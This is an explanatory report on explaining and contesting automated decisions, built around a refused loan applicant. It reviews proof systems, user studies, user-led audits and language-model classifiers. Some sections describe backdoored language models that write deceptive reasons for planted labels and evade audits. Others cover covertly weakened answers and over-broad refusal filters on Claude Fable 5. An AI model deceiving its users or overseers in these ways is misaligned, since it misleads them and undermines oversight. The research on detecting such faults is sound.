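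The owner can't aim its false answers at the cases that matter, so it has to spread them over the whole pool. Godinot and colleagues prove that the owner then needs substantially more false answers to hide the same gap, which gives the canaries a better chance of exposing the deception. The protocol requires no change to the model, and Godinot and colleagues consider the extra computation negligible.

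The protocol still does not force anyone to tell the truth. Without canaries, an owner could falsify answers throughout the pool, and the auditor would collect false answers even though the collection is secret. Goyal and colleagues found that an auditor could not detect swapped answers from outputs alone, and canaries make detection possible only because the auditor already knows some of the answers. The protocol also needs an authority that can make the owner take part. It produces a more trustworthy measurement of the gap between two groups, which would help the regulator and the journalist. Ana would learn that area B does worse, but not why the lender refused her.

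### Proving that the owner followed the procedure

*ExpProof*, by Yadav and colleagues, lets a model owner prove, without revealing the weights, that it used the same model for the decision and the explanation, and that it ran the explanation method properly. A customer can't see either of these things. The system explains decisions with LIME.

Before any customer applies, the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the commitment, and the owner can't later find different weights that match it. The owner also fixes LIME's settings, either by publishing them or by committing to them in the same way. The model's general design, such as the number of layers in a network, is public.

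LIME generates its cases at random, so an owner could keep drawing new ones until it got an explanation it liked. To prevent this, the owner first commits to a secret random number, and the customer then sends another. The system uses the sum of the two numbers to generate the cases. Neither side can control the result, because the owner chose its number before seeing the customer's, and the customer never sees the owner's.

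**The proof.** The owner returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. If the owner followed the procedure, the proof always passes the customer's check. If it did not, the chance of producing a proof that passes is negligible. The proof covers every step of the calculation:

1. The invented cases come from the shared random number.
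2. Each case has the correct weight for its similarity to the customer.
3. The outputs for these cases come from the model in the sealed envelope.
4. LIME's formula fits those outputs about as well as any formula of its kind could.

In the last step, the owner searches for the best formula outside the zero-knowledge proof, because searching inside it would be very slow. The owner also supplies a second set of numbers from which the customer's software can calculate a lower limit on the error of any formula. If the error of the owner's formula is close to this limit, the formula must be close to the best, and nobody has to repeat the search.

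Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three sets of census and credit data with 14 to 23 features, using 300 invented cases for each explanation. For neural networks, the owner took at most 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the customer took at most 0.12 seconds to check it. Each proof was at most 13 KB. Most of the work therefore falls on the owner, which is the reverse of a consistency check. A version that first searches for the nearest case with the opposite result took almost five minutes per proof, but its explanations were at least as faithful to the model.

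The models were very small, either networks with two layers of 16 units or forests of five or six trees. The proof system can't handle ordinary decimals, and rounding the networks' weights lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point. The owner's computer had 64 processors and 256 GB of memory. At 1.5 minutes each, proofs for 10,000 refusals would keep such a computer busy for more than ten days. A lender could manage that, especially if only some applicants asked for a proof. The experiments don't show how much computation a model with billions of weights would need.

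A valid proof shows only that the owner ran LIME correctly, with the settings it had fixed, on the model it had committed to. The settings may be poor, since the owner can choose them before making the commitment. Yadav and colleagues also say that their system offers no protection if the owner has built the model to give biased decisions and innocent-looking explanations. Ruling that out would require a further proof of how the owner trained the model. Everyone also has to see the same commitment. Otherwise, the owner could use a different model for each customer.

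Most importantly, a correct explanation can be uninformative, as Günther and colleagues showed for several other methods. If Ana's lender committed to the wide range of invented incomes, from 2 to 62, and to naming only one feature, LIME would again name her income. The proof would pass, and Ana would have a mathematical guarantee for an explanation that leaves out area B.

To explain a decision, *ExpProof* already has to prove what the committed model would decide about each invented applicant. A lender could use that step alone to prove the answer to a better question: what would the model have decided about someone with Ana's income, Ana's debt and an address in area A? The answer would be "approve", and Ana could check in a fraction of a second that it came from the model that refused her.

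## Studies of non-developers using explanations to judge classifiers

Ana would get that answer only if she thought to ask about her address. Several research groups have tested whether explanations help people who did not build a classifier find its faults, including faults they had no reason to suspect.

### Finding a fault without a hint

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied spurious cues, which predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with it. In their motivating example, an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays using a hospital's tag on the image. They created similar faults by adding a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. When they added the cue to a new image, the faulty models switched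 to that class more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for sound models.

They then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing. They compared three kinds of explanation with a control condition that showed only the model's outputs:

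- SmoothGrad, a feature attribution, highlights the pixels that most affect an output.
- TCAV scores how much an output depends on a concept, such as floppy ears, that the user defines with example images.
- Training-point ranking lists the training images that had the most influence on an output.

The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
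|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people without a warning, because a rating of 3 does not count as rejecting the model. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model.

The ratings are a little more encouraging than that conclusion. Among people who were not warned, those given SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while those given no explanation rated the two the same. But a one-point gap is weak evidence, because people who were warned and given no explanation rated the faulty model a point higher.

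The researchers also compared the explanations without participants. Feature attributions often highlighted the tag even when the model did not use it, so a critic who trusted them might wrongly conclude that the model relied on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

All three methods need access to a model's internals, which most outside critics do not have. A critic who already suspects that the tag affects the outputs can check with only black-box access, by adding the tag to some images and watching what changes. The researchers used this test to confirm the faults in their models. The explanations helped people least when they did not already suspect the tag, which is when a critic would find an explanation most valuable.

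A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown spurious cues after all. It proposes scoring explanation methods by comparing their explanations for models with and without a spurious cue. Explanations can help find the fault only if they differ measurably between the two models, but a person looking at one model has no second set to compare.

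### Surrogate trees and fairness dashboards

The evidence on surrogates is thinner. In *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, Di Castro and Bertini (2019) built an interactive display of a global surrogate tree for developers and for experts in fields such as health care and finance who know little about machine learning. They tested it on only five people, all students with extensive machine learning experience.

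The participants first practised on a simple dataset about flowers and answered every question correctly. They then explored a surrogate for a credit risk classifier and described what it had learned. Two spent almost an hour on this and worked out many relationships between the features and the classifications. The test had no comparison group. It suggests that trained people can read a surrogate tree, but not that a debt adviser could, or that either would learn more from the tree than from a list of decisions.

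The trees were also large. For a neural network trained on the credit data, a tree with 101 nodes had a fidelity of 94.2%, and perfect fidelity required 325 nodes. If the 101-node tree splits in two at each step, it has 51 end points, each corresponding to a rule, which is far more than the seven or so rules that people can probably follow at once. Users can collapse branches to make the tree smaller, but this reduces fidelity.

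Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested a dashboard that shows how a classifier that suggests job vacancies treats different groups of candidates, but not the rule it uses. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and built in age, gender and language biases. The dashboard gives each group's scores on four measures of fairness, such as how often the classifier suggests a vacancy to people in that group compared with the average.

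The participants were 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. Each chose an attribute and named the group they thought was treated worst, and 42 of the 70 were right. Another 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "women". The other 14 answered incorrectly, but only four of them named the wrong group.

Few of them understood the measures well. The median score on a test of how the dashboard worked was 40% beforehand and 43% afterwards. The time people spent on the task predicted who would find the right group, but their test scores and confidence did not. The employees did no better than the job seekers. People who already knew about fairness measures felt that they understood the dashboard, but scored little better on the test.

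Verheyden and colleagues did not compare the dashboard with anything else, and its main page shows the groups with the worst scores, so participants could almost read the answer off the page. Even so, they did better than most participants did with explanations in the dog-breed study. A journalist with a similar dashboard for Ana's lender could probably see that area B does worse. The lender might reply that people there earn less, and the journalist would then need to understand the measures to judge whether that explained the gap.

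### Explanations that reassure

An explanation can also make people less likely to notice a fault. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) used records of American law graduates to build a deliberately unfair model, which predicts that every Black man will fail the bar exam and that everyone else will pass. The model is 93.7% accurate, whereas predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8% of the time.

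Researchers showed 83 people from a paid online panel eight exam candidates each, with a model's predictions, and asked whether each candidate would pass. One group saw little more than the candidate's profile and the prediction. A second group also saw accuracy figures. A third saw these figures, charts of how the candidate compared with others, and profiles of similar candidates. Everything in the displays was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender. For the similar candidates, the researchers showed the real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

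People who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also trusted it more than the group with the least information did (25.3 versus 16.8 on the study's scale). In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in the other two groups, and nobody in any group worked out the rule.

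The evidence on perceived fairness is weaker. The extra information raised ratings of racial fairness from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 7, but had no clear effect on ratings of gender bias, overall bias or ethics. The experiment also had no group that saw a useful explanation, such as a feature attribution naming race. It therefore shows that irrelevant facts can reassure people, but it doesn't show that explanations in general do.

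Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, found nearly the opposite with explanations that did show which features mattered. Across several studies, 818 non-experts looked at explanations of loan decisions, including LIME, SHAP and anchors. They answered questions about what the model would decide and which features influenced it, then said whether they thought it was biased and whether they trusted it. The better a display helped people understand a biased model, the more bias they saw and the less they trusted it.

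The effects were modest. Stating each feature's influence explicitly improved bias detection by about 0.22 standard deviations. Reducing the model's actual bias raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations, but changing the display so that people noticed less bias, while understanding the model about as well, also raised trust by 0.19. An owner could therefore change only the display and gain a good part of the trust that comes from a fairer model.

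The two studies are compatible if the important difference is whether the explanation includes the feature that causes the problem. If Ana's lender sent her its accuracy figures and a chart comparing her income with other applicants', she would be in the position of Correll's third group. A SHAP explanation that named her address would put her closer to Kaufman's participants, but the lender could choose a reference group that kept her address out of the explanation.

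Someone who knows about a bias can also state it outright. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes a parole exercise in which 48 non-experts used charts that showed the model's ethnic bias relative to an outside standard of fairness, and reports that the charts made their decisions fairer. Such charts could help a parole board correct for a known bias, but they do not help a critic discover one, because whoever draws the chart has to measure the bias first.

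### Trust and the wish to appeal

Owners may welcome explanations because they discourage complaints. A November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received none.

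On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with the general explanation and 4.33 with the specific one. Trust rose mainly because people felt the court respected them. The researchers see explanations as a way for courts to make their decisions seem more legitimate.

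Whether fewer appeals are good depends on who stops appealing. Suppose a lender refuses 500 people, 100 of them by mistake, and 30% of each group appeal. That leads to 150 appeals and leaves 70 mistakes unchallenged. A soothing explanation might lower the rate to 10% in both groups, resulting in 50 appeals and 90 unchallenged mistakes. An informative one might raise the rate to 70% among those refused by mistake and lower it to 5% among the rest, resulting in 90 appeals and 30 unchallenged mistakes. Both explanations reduce appeals, but only the second helps people like Ana.

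The groups described in the release differed in the explanation they received, not in whether the ruling was sound, so the results cannot distinguish between these two possibilities. It is still a worrying sign that the general explanation reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as the specific one did, because a description of how a system works gives no information about whether a particular ruling was right.

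Trust also depends heavily on whether people get what they want. In an online experiment by the psychologist Pfeuffer, 929 people judged AI systems that allocate resources. Whether the outcome was favourable predicted their ratings of fairness and trust better than any other single factor, including how transparent the system was. A lender that surveyed all its applicants about its explanations might get good ratings mainly from those it had approved.

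### Paid participants and real disputes

In most of these experiments, the participants had nothing at stake. Verheyden et al. and Correll et al. recruited theirs through Prolific, which pays people by the hour to take part in studies. Someone who has just lost a loan might examine an explanation more carefully. Participants who spent longer on the task tended to do better, which suggests that this would help, so the experiments may underestimate how well motivated critics would do. However, Ana has only one decision to examine, while the participants in Correll et al. had eight.

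The faults were also unusually extreme. A model that fails every Black man is much easier to catch than one that gives slightly lower scores to people from one area, so people who miss the first kind of fault will probably miss the second.

Most of the explanations were also honest, since the researchers who chose them had no reason to hide anything. The exception was the "trust junk" study, though every fact it presented was true. A lender in a dispute has less reason to be helpful, so these studies give roughly an upper limit on what people in Ana's position could learn from the same methods.

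None of the experiments tracked the outcome of a complaint, so they don't show whether participants who notice a bias can persuade a lender or a court to reverse a decision. Evaluations of AI in real institutions have similar gaps. According to a review in the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), evaluations of AI in the justice system often measure efficiency and task performance, but seldom fairness or whether people understand the system.

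Testing explanations automatically does not avoid these problems. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), a study of hate-speech classifiers, includes a small test in which people used explanations to judge how much a prediction relied on race. The results suggest that the way people interpret explanations may not match the study's automatic method of evaluating them.

### Audits by ordinary users

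People who use a system every day often find faults in it without any explanation of the model. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) argue in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* that expert audits often miss serious problems because they take place outside everyday use of the system.

For example, Twitter users suspected that the site's tool for cropping image previews favoured white faces over Black ones, so they posted test images, built on each other's results and looked for counter-evidence. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) notes that Twitter had already carried out an internal audit for bias. Some user-driven audits have led large technology companies to change an algorithm or stop using it, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023).

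DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, studied how users find such problems. They interviewed 23 people who were searching Google Images for harmful results, then asked them to keep a diary for 14 days and discuss some of the cases in groups. The diaries contained 160 reports of possible harm, about race, gender, disability, religion, body type and other characteristics. Participants mostly chose where to look based on their own experience of prejudice, which an expert from a different background may not share. Discussion with others helped them interpret what they found.

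The reports described possible harms that had not been confirmed as faults, and no experts searched the same systems for comparison. Participants received $5 per report, up to $30, which may have encouraged them to report doubtful cases. The results also depend on who took part, since people with different experiences would have looked elsewhere. No volunteers described themselves as very conservative. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) adds that people in crowdsourced audits often disagree and can rely on mistaken theories of how a system works.

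DeVos and colleagues also mention Apple Card holders who reported that the card's algorithm set lower credit limits for women. Ana and her neighbours could start the same way, by comparing their letters with those of people in area A who have similar finances.

Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, developed a tool that helps one person to audit a whole system. Their test case was Perspective API, a classifier that scores how toxic a comment is and that news sites use to moderate discussions. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from the university where most of the team worked, describes the steps:

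1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample includes extra comments close to the threshold between toxic and non-toxic.
2. In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a small model that predicts how this user would rate a much larger set of comments.
3. The user picks a topic, and the tool shows where the classifier disagrees with the predicted ratings.
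4. The user looks at examples, selects those that seem to be real errors, and writes a report for the developer.

The small model is a surrogate for the user, not for the classifier. Twenty answers can be enough because the model also draws on the ratings that many different people gave to the classifier's training data. Some of the disagreements will come from the model's wrong predictions, so the user has to read the comments before reporting anything.

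Lam and colleagues tried it with 17 people with no technical background. An audit of several topics took about half an hour. The participants found the same kinds of problem as earlier expert audits, and some that those audits had rarely reported. The classifier missed veiled hate that reinforces stigma. It too often flagged slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed, and comments on sensitive topics such as race or sexual assault.

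The study is small and compares the participants with published audits, not with experts who had the same tool and the same half hour. The additional findings still make sense, because a person has to know how a community uses a word to see that a comment containing it was misclassified. A feature attribution would show that the slur raised the toxicity score, but not that the speaker meant it affectionately.

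The participants sometimes disagreed about what counted as a mistake. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when a comment used it as an insult, while others objected to any use of it. Explaining the classifier would not settle this, because they disagreed about what it should do. *WeAudit* (2025) presents a way for users to discuss such cases before they report them. In that study, 45 people spent three weeks auditing an image generator.

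Lam thinks outsiders could run these audits without a company's cooperation, but they would first need a suitable dataset and would then have to rely on public pressure to get anything changed. A dataset of comments is fairly easy to collect, but one for loans would consist of the applications and decisions that Ana's lender keeps private.

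## Language-model classifiers and the safety filters of AI services

Comments are harder to classify than loan applications, because a toxicity classifier must handle whatever people type, while Ana's lender uses three recorded facts. Many organisations now use general-purpose language models for this kind of work. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, think these models are most useful when the categories change faster than anyone can retrain an ordinary classifier, for instance when a website keeps updating its moderation rules. The website can write the new rules into the model's instructions.

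Text has no short list of features for a surrogate or an attribution to use. If each word is a feature, a 300-word letter has 300 features, with far too many combinations to test. Possible counterfactuals are also practically unlimited, since people can reword a sentence in countless ways. But part of the rule is now a set of plain-language instructions, which an owner could publish without revealing any weights. The instructions would show only what the owner wanted, not how the model applies them.

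A language model can also write a reason for its label. The explanations in earlier sections come from separate methods, but this reason is another output of the model itself, and nothing guarantees that it describes the calculation behind the label.

### Three claims about a written reason

Suppose Ana's lender replaces its formula with a language model that happens to make the same decisions. The model refuses her and adds that an income of 32 is low for someone with a debt of 10. Liu and Zou distinguish three things that this sentence might get right:

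- **It is grounded in the input.** Ana's application really does contain those two figures. She can check this herself.
- **It supports the label.** The two figures would be enough for a refusal. To test this, someone could send the model an application that gives only the income and the debt. If the model approves it, the stated reason was not sufficient.
- **It caused the label.** The model refused Ana because of those figures. To test this, someone has to change the facts and see whether the decision changes.

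The last test shows that raising Ana's income to 35 would turn the refusal into an approval, so her income was a cause. Changing her address would do the same, but the model's explanation leaves out her address. The explanation is true but incomplete, and she can't discover that by reading it.

### Detecting tampered classifiers from their reasons

It is usually hard to test whether a stated reason is the real cause of a classification, because nobody knows the real cause. Backdoors that researchers plant themselves are an exception, because the researchers know why the model gave the label. A backdoor is a hidden fault that someone plants during training, so that any text containing a secret trigger gets a label the attacker has chosen. The classifier works normally on all other text, so ordinary accuracy tests miss the fault.

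Liu and Zou used this to test an audit they call Groundedness Drift. The auditor knows nothing about the trigger and has only black-box access, but can ask the model for a label and a short reason. A simple program then compares the reason with the input:

drift = 1 − the larger of (word overlap, clause similarity)

Word overlap is the share of the reason's meaningful words that also occur in the input. Clause similarity measures how closely the reason matches the most similar clause of the input, giving rarer words more weight. Suppose a film review complains that the plot drags and the acting is wooden. A reason that mentions both has a drift of 0. If a trigger forces the label "positive" and the model writes that the film is a heartwarming delight, the drift is close to 1.

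The auditor first runs the audit on 256 ordinary texts and sets each label's threshold so that about 5% of the texts exceed it. A person then reviews any new text that exceeds a threshold.

The researchers planted four kinds of backdoor in two language models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion weights. They tested five classification tasks, two on the sentiment of film reviews and the others on question types, toxic comments and news topics. The attacks succeeded at least 98.7% of the time without the audit, but fewer than 2% succeeded with it in 37 of the 40 combinations of model, task and backdoor. The audit used one query per text and flagged at most 3.7% of the ordinary texts in the final test.

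All three exceptions involved Qwen and news topics. In two of them, 5.6% and 9.8% of attacks got through. In the third, where the trigger was designed to blend into its surroundings, 50.3% did. With the same kind of backdoor in Mistral, only 1% of attacks got through, so the result seems to depend on how each model writes its reasons.

Liu and Zou also tried a detector that prompts the model to reason about the text and then checks whether the reasoning agrees with the label. It usually missed almost all the attacks. A tampered model can produce reasoning that agrees with the wrong label, so a reason that fits the decision should not by itself reassure a critic.

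These attackers had not tried to disguise the reasons. When the researchers also trained Qwen to give grounded-looking reasons for the planted label on news topics, Groundedness Drift mostly failed. It missed 69% to 92% of attacks, even with a looser limit that sent 10% of ordinary texts to review.

A second audit did somewhat better. It prompts the model to quote the passages that support its label, then to classify the quotations alone, the text without them, and separate parts such as the title and first sentence. Texts with conflicting labels go to review. This reduced the share of successful attacks to between 46% and 63%, which Liu and Zou consider too high for automatic blocking. The audit also relies on the tampered model to check its own evidence.

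They conclude that their audits give a strong signal about grounding and a partial one about support, and that verifying the cause is still an open problem. They also cite Ge and colleagues (2025), who found that models with backdoors can write explanations that rationalise the planted label. Both models in the experiments are small by current standards, and a stronger one might write more convincing rationalisations.

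Neither audit would necessarily help Ana. A reason that mentions her income and debt is fully grounded, so her refusal would pass the first audit even though the reason leaves out her address.

### The filters on Claude Fable 5

AI companies also use classifiers to decide which requests their models may answer. One well-documented dispute concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described separate AI systems that flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing model). An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer the flagged requests. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened and reported that it affected fewer than 5% of sessions. It also warned that the filters would catch some harmless requests, because it had chosen cautious filters to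 release the model sooner.

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users see a notice of the switch and that a label shows which model answered. The notice was easier to miss in the programming tool Claude Code. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so outside evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

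*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a fourth filter, which was disclosed in a paragraph of a 319-page document. When Fable detected a request about developing advanced AI, it would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that it would hinder people who develop AI for diseases such as cancer. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the filter visible.

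For an outside critic, a hidden filter is worse than an unexplained refusal. Ana at least knows there is a decision to challenge, whereas a researcher who gets a weakened answer may conclude that the model is bad at the task, and might even publish that conclusion.

The other filters have changed several times since. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable, and Anthropic withdrew it for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Fable returned on 1 July with an additional classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that this classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

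In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In tests, the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Users can now get help with everyday matters such as lab results and symptoms, but the filter still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

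Fable 5.1 followed in September with a narrower cybersecurity filter, which addressed a commercial problem as well as a scientific one. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models says its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. According to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5.1, the new filter still triggers more readily than the one on Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

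### Telling an error from a policy

A user whose request gets blocked will want to know whether the filter misunderstood it or Anthropic meant to block it. For cybersecurity, Anthropic published a detailed list of uses after the model's return in July, in four categories:

| Category | Example | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a system's security by breaking into it | Block until there are better ways to verify who is asking |
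| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, or fixing a known flaw | Allow, while accepting some false alarms |

A user blocked while debugging can tell from this list that the block was a mistake, and a penetration tester can tell that it was intended. The third category is less helpful because a block there could be a mistake or intended.

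Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. This makes it harder to tell errors from policy. The company can agree that a particular request was harmless and still defend blocking it, much as a lender can defend a threshold that excludes some people who would have repaid.

The same ambiguity affects the published figures. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that the new cybersecurity filter blocks 60% fewer false positives (harmless requests wrongly flagged), but later uses the 60% to refer to the average number of interventions per session in Claude Code. Part of the reduction came from a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was allowed to do only to a limited extent. This policy change would have lowered the number of interventions even if the classifier had become no more accurate.

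None of these figures is an error rate. The launch figure of 5% is the share of sessions in which a filter fired, rightly or wrongly. The 85% and 60% figures are reductions from baselines that the announcements do not give. The help page states that false-positive rates are lowest for the biology, distillation and AI-development filters, but does not give the rates.

An average can also hide large differences between cases. At launch, the figure for all sessions was below 5%, but a biologist would have found almost every professional question blocked. In the same way, the overall fidelity of the journalist's surrogate hid its mistakes in area B.

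### Exemptions and appeals

People with a professional need can apply for an exemption. Anthropic has separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and accepted applicants can use models with fewer restrictions in their field. When Fable 5.1 came out, the most capable version, Claude Mythos 5.1, was available only to a set of US organisations, though the company planned to expand access.

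Users can also rewrite a blocked request and try again, or report it with a feedback button. Anthropic uses the reports to improve the filters, but the help page doesn't describe a way to appeal an individual block.

In the terms used for Ana's loan, the verification programmes offer recourse, since nobody has to accept that the earlier block was wrong. The feedback button is closer to contestation, but it may help only future users. This limitation is less serious than it would be for a loan, because a blocked user normally still gets an answer from a capable model. It matters more to a researcher whose work depends on the stronger model.

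### What a detailed reason would give away

The case for saying little is that every detail helps people trying to get past the filter. If a notice quoted the sentence that triggered a block, an attacker could reword that sentence until the request went through. A score would make this even easier by showing whether each attempt was getting closer. Ana's lender also worries about applicants gaming its rule, but the harm there is money lost on bad loans, whereas Anthropic's filters are supposed to prevent large cyberattacks and biological weapons.

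Telling users that a filter has acted, even without explaining why, may increase the number of harmless requests it catches. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that it had hidden the AI-development filter because people can probe a visible filter, so a visible one has to be more robust. A hidden filter could be narrower and catch very few harmless requests. When the company made the filter visible, it told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

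The argument for disclosing more is that a critic can't dispute a decision without knowing what it was about. This is a particular problem for Fable because the filters check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A user may be blocked because of a sentence in a document somebody else wrote. A notice could at least say whether the trigger was in the message, a file or a web page. That would save an honest user a lot of guessing and tell an attacker fairly little, since attackers usually know which part of their request is dangerous.

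Users of Fable, unlike Ana, can already investigate a block by deleting part of a request, sending it again and seeing whether the notice reappears. Attackers can do the same, so Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including those that the biology filter stops before the model has written anything. The company says this is to disrupt coordinated attacks, but a biologist who tests the filter to show that it is too broad also has to pay for those requests.

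Google's Perspective API, the toxicity classifier in the study by Lam and colleagues, was much more open and gave outsiders a score for any comment. This also let people find insults that would pass the filter. But the worst result was usually an offensive comment on a news site, so the openness was probably worth the risk. The same openness would be harder to defend for a filter against biological weapons, though much of the dispute over Fable was about ordinary medical questions, where the danger is closer to that of an offensive comment.

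### Error rates and outside testers

Publishing error rates would give critics something to dispute without telling attackers how to word a request. Anthropic has published them for another system, in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude records whether the request might be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and a one-sentence explanation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

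The figures measure agreement with another classifier, which may have its own faults. They cover only the flags, not the explanations, so they don't show whether the reason Claude gives is the real cause of its assessment.

Most of a filter's flags can be wrong even when its false-positive rate is low. Suppose a filter flags 1% of harmless conversations and 78% of harmful ones. If it checks a million harmless conversations and a thousand harmful ones, it will flag 10,000 and 780 respectively, so only about 7% of its flags will be correct. A provider could truthfully publish only the 1% false-positive rate, but a flagged user would also want to know how often flags are correct. Critics need both figures, preferably for each subject separately.

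Outsiders may not trust figures a company calculates about itself, but vetted testers could check them. Anthropic already gives such testers access, but its published results mostly cover whether harmful requests get through. Before the launch, people offered rewards for finding weaknesses spent over 1,000 hours searching without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the filters across many tasks. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reviewed the safeguards before the model returned in July, and two outside organisations tested the safeguards of Fable 5.1.

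Testing for the opposite error would be easier in some ways, because the testers would not need dangerous material. Biologists could write harmless questions of the kinds Anthropic says it wants to allow and count how many the filter blocks. If the true rate were 1%, a test with 4,000 questions would usually come within about 0.3 percentage points of it. The testers could publish the rate for each subject and keep the questions private, so that the company could not tune the filter to them.

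An individual biologist could not learn from such a test whether their own request was among the mistakes. Someone with access to the conversation and the filter's rules would have to review the case. At launch, Anthropic required all conversations with the model to be stored for 30 days, partly to identify false positives, so a reviewer would have had the necessary record if the user complained in time. Some business customers can now use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic keeping their data. This protects their privacy, but they would have to supply the evidence themselves.

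## Legal rights to an explanation when the model is a trade secret

In the European Union, some customers can make a company supply evidence about its model even when the company regards the model as a trade secret. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her credit standing as too low. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that specialises in such assessments, had carried it out.

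The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed this right by neither providing the information nor adequately explaining why it could not. The ruling was final but did not settle what the firm had to disclose. When CK tried to enforce it, the Administrative Court of Vienna put that question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts. The CJEU answered three years later in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22.

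The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. One suitable way might be to give her a counterfactual, telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Sending her only the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog article on the EU's rules, adds that describing every step in the calculation would fail for the same reason. The explanation must also let her challenge the decision.

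Ana's lender could easily meet this standard because its rule is so short, but the letter it sent probably doesn't. The letter told Ana only that she would have got the loan with an income of 35. That is the kind of counterfactual the Court suggests, but it doesn't tell her that the lender used her address. On a plain reading of the ruling, a lender can choose which counterfactual to send but can't use that choice to hide a feature that affected the decision. It is less clear whether the lender would have to tell Ana why it used her address.

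### Weighing the trade secret

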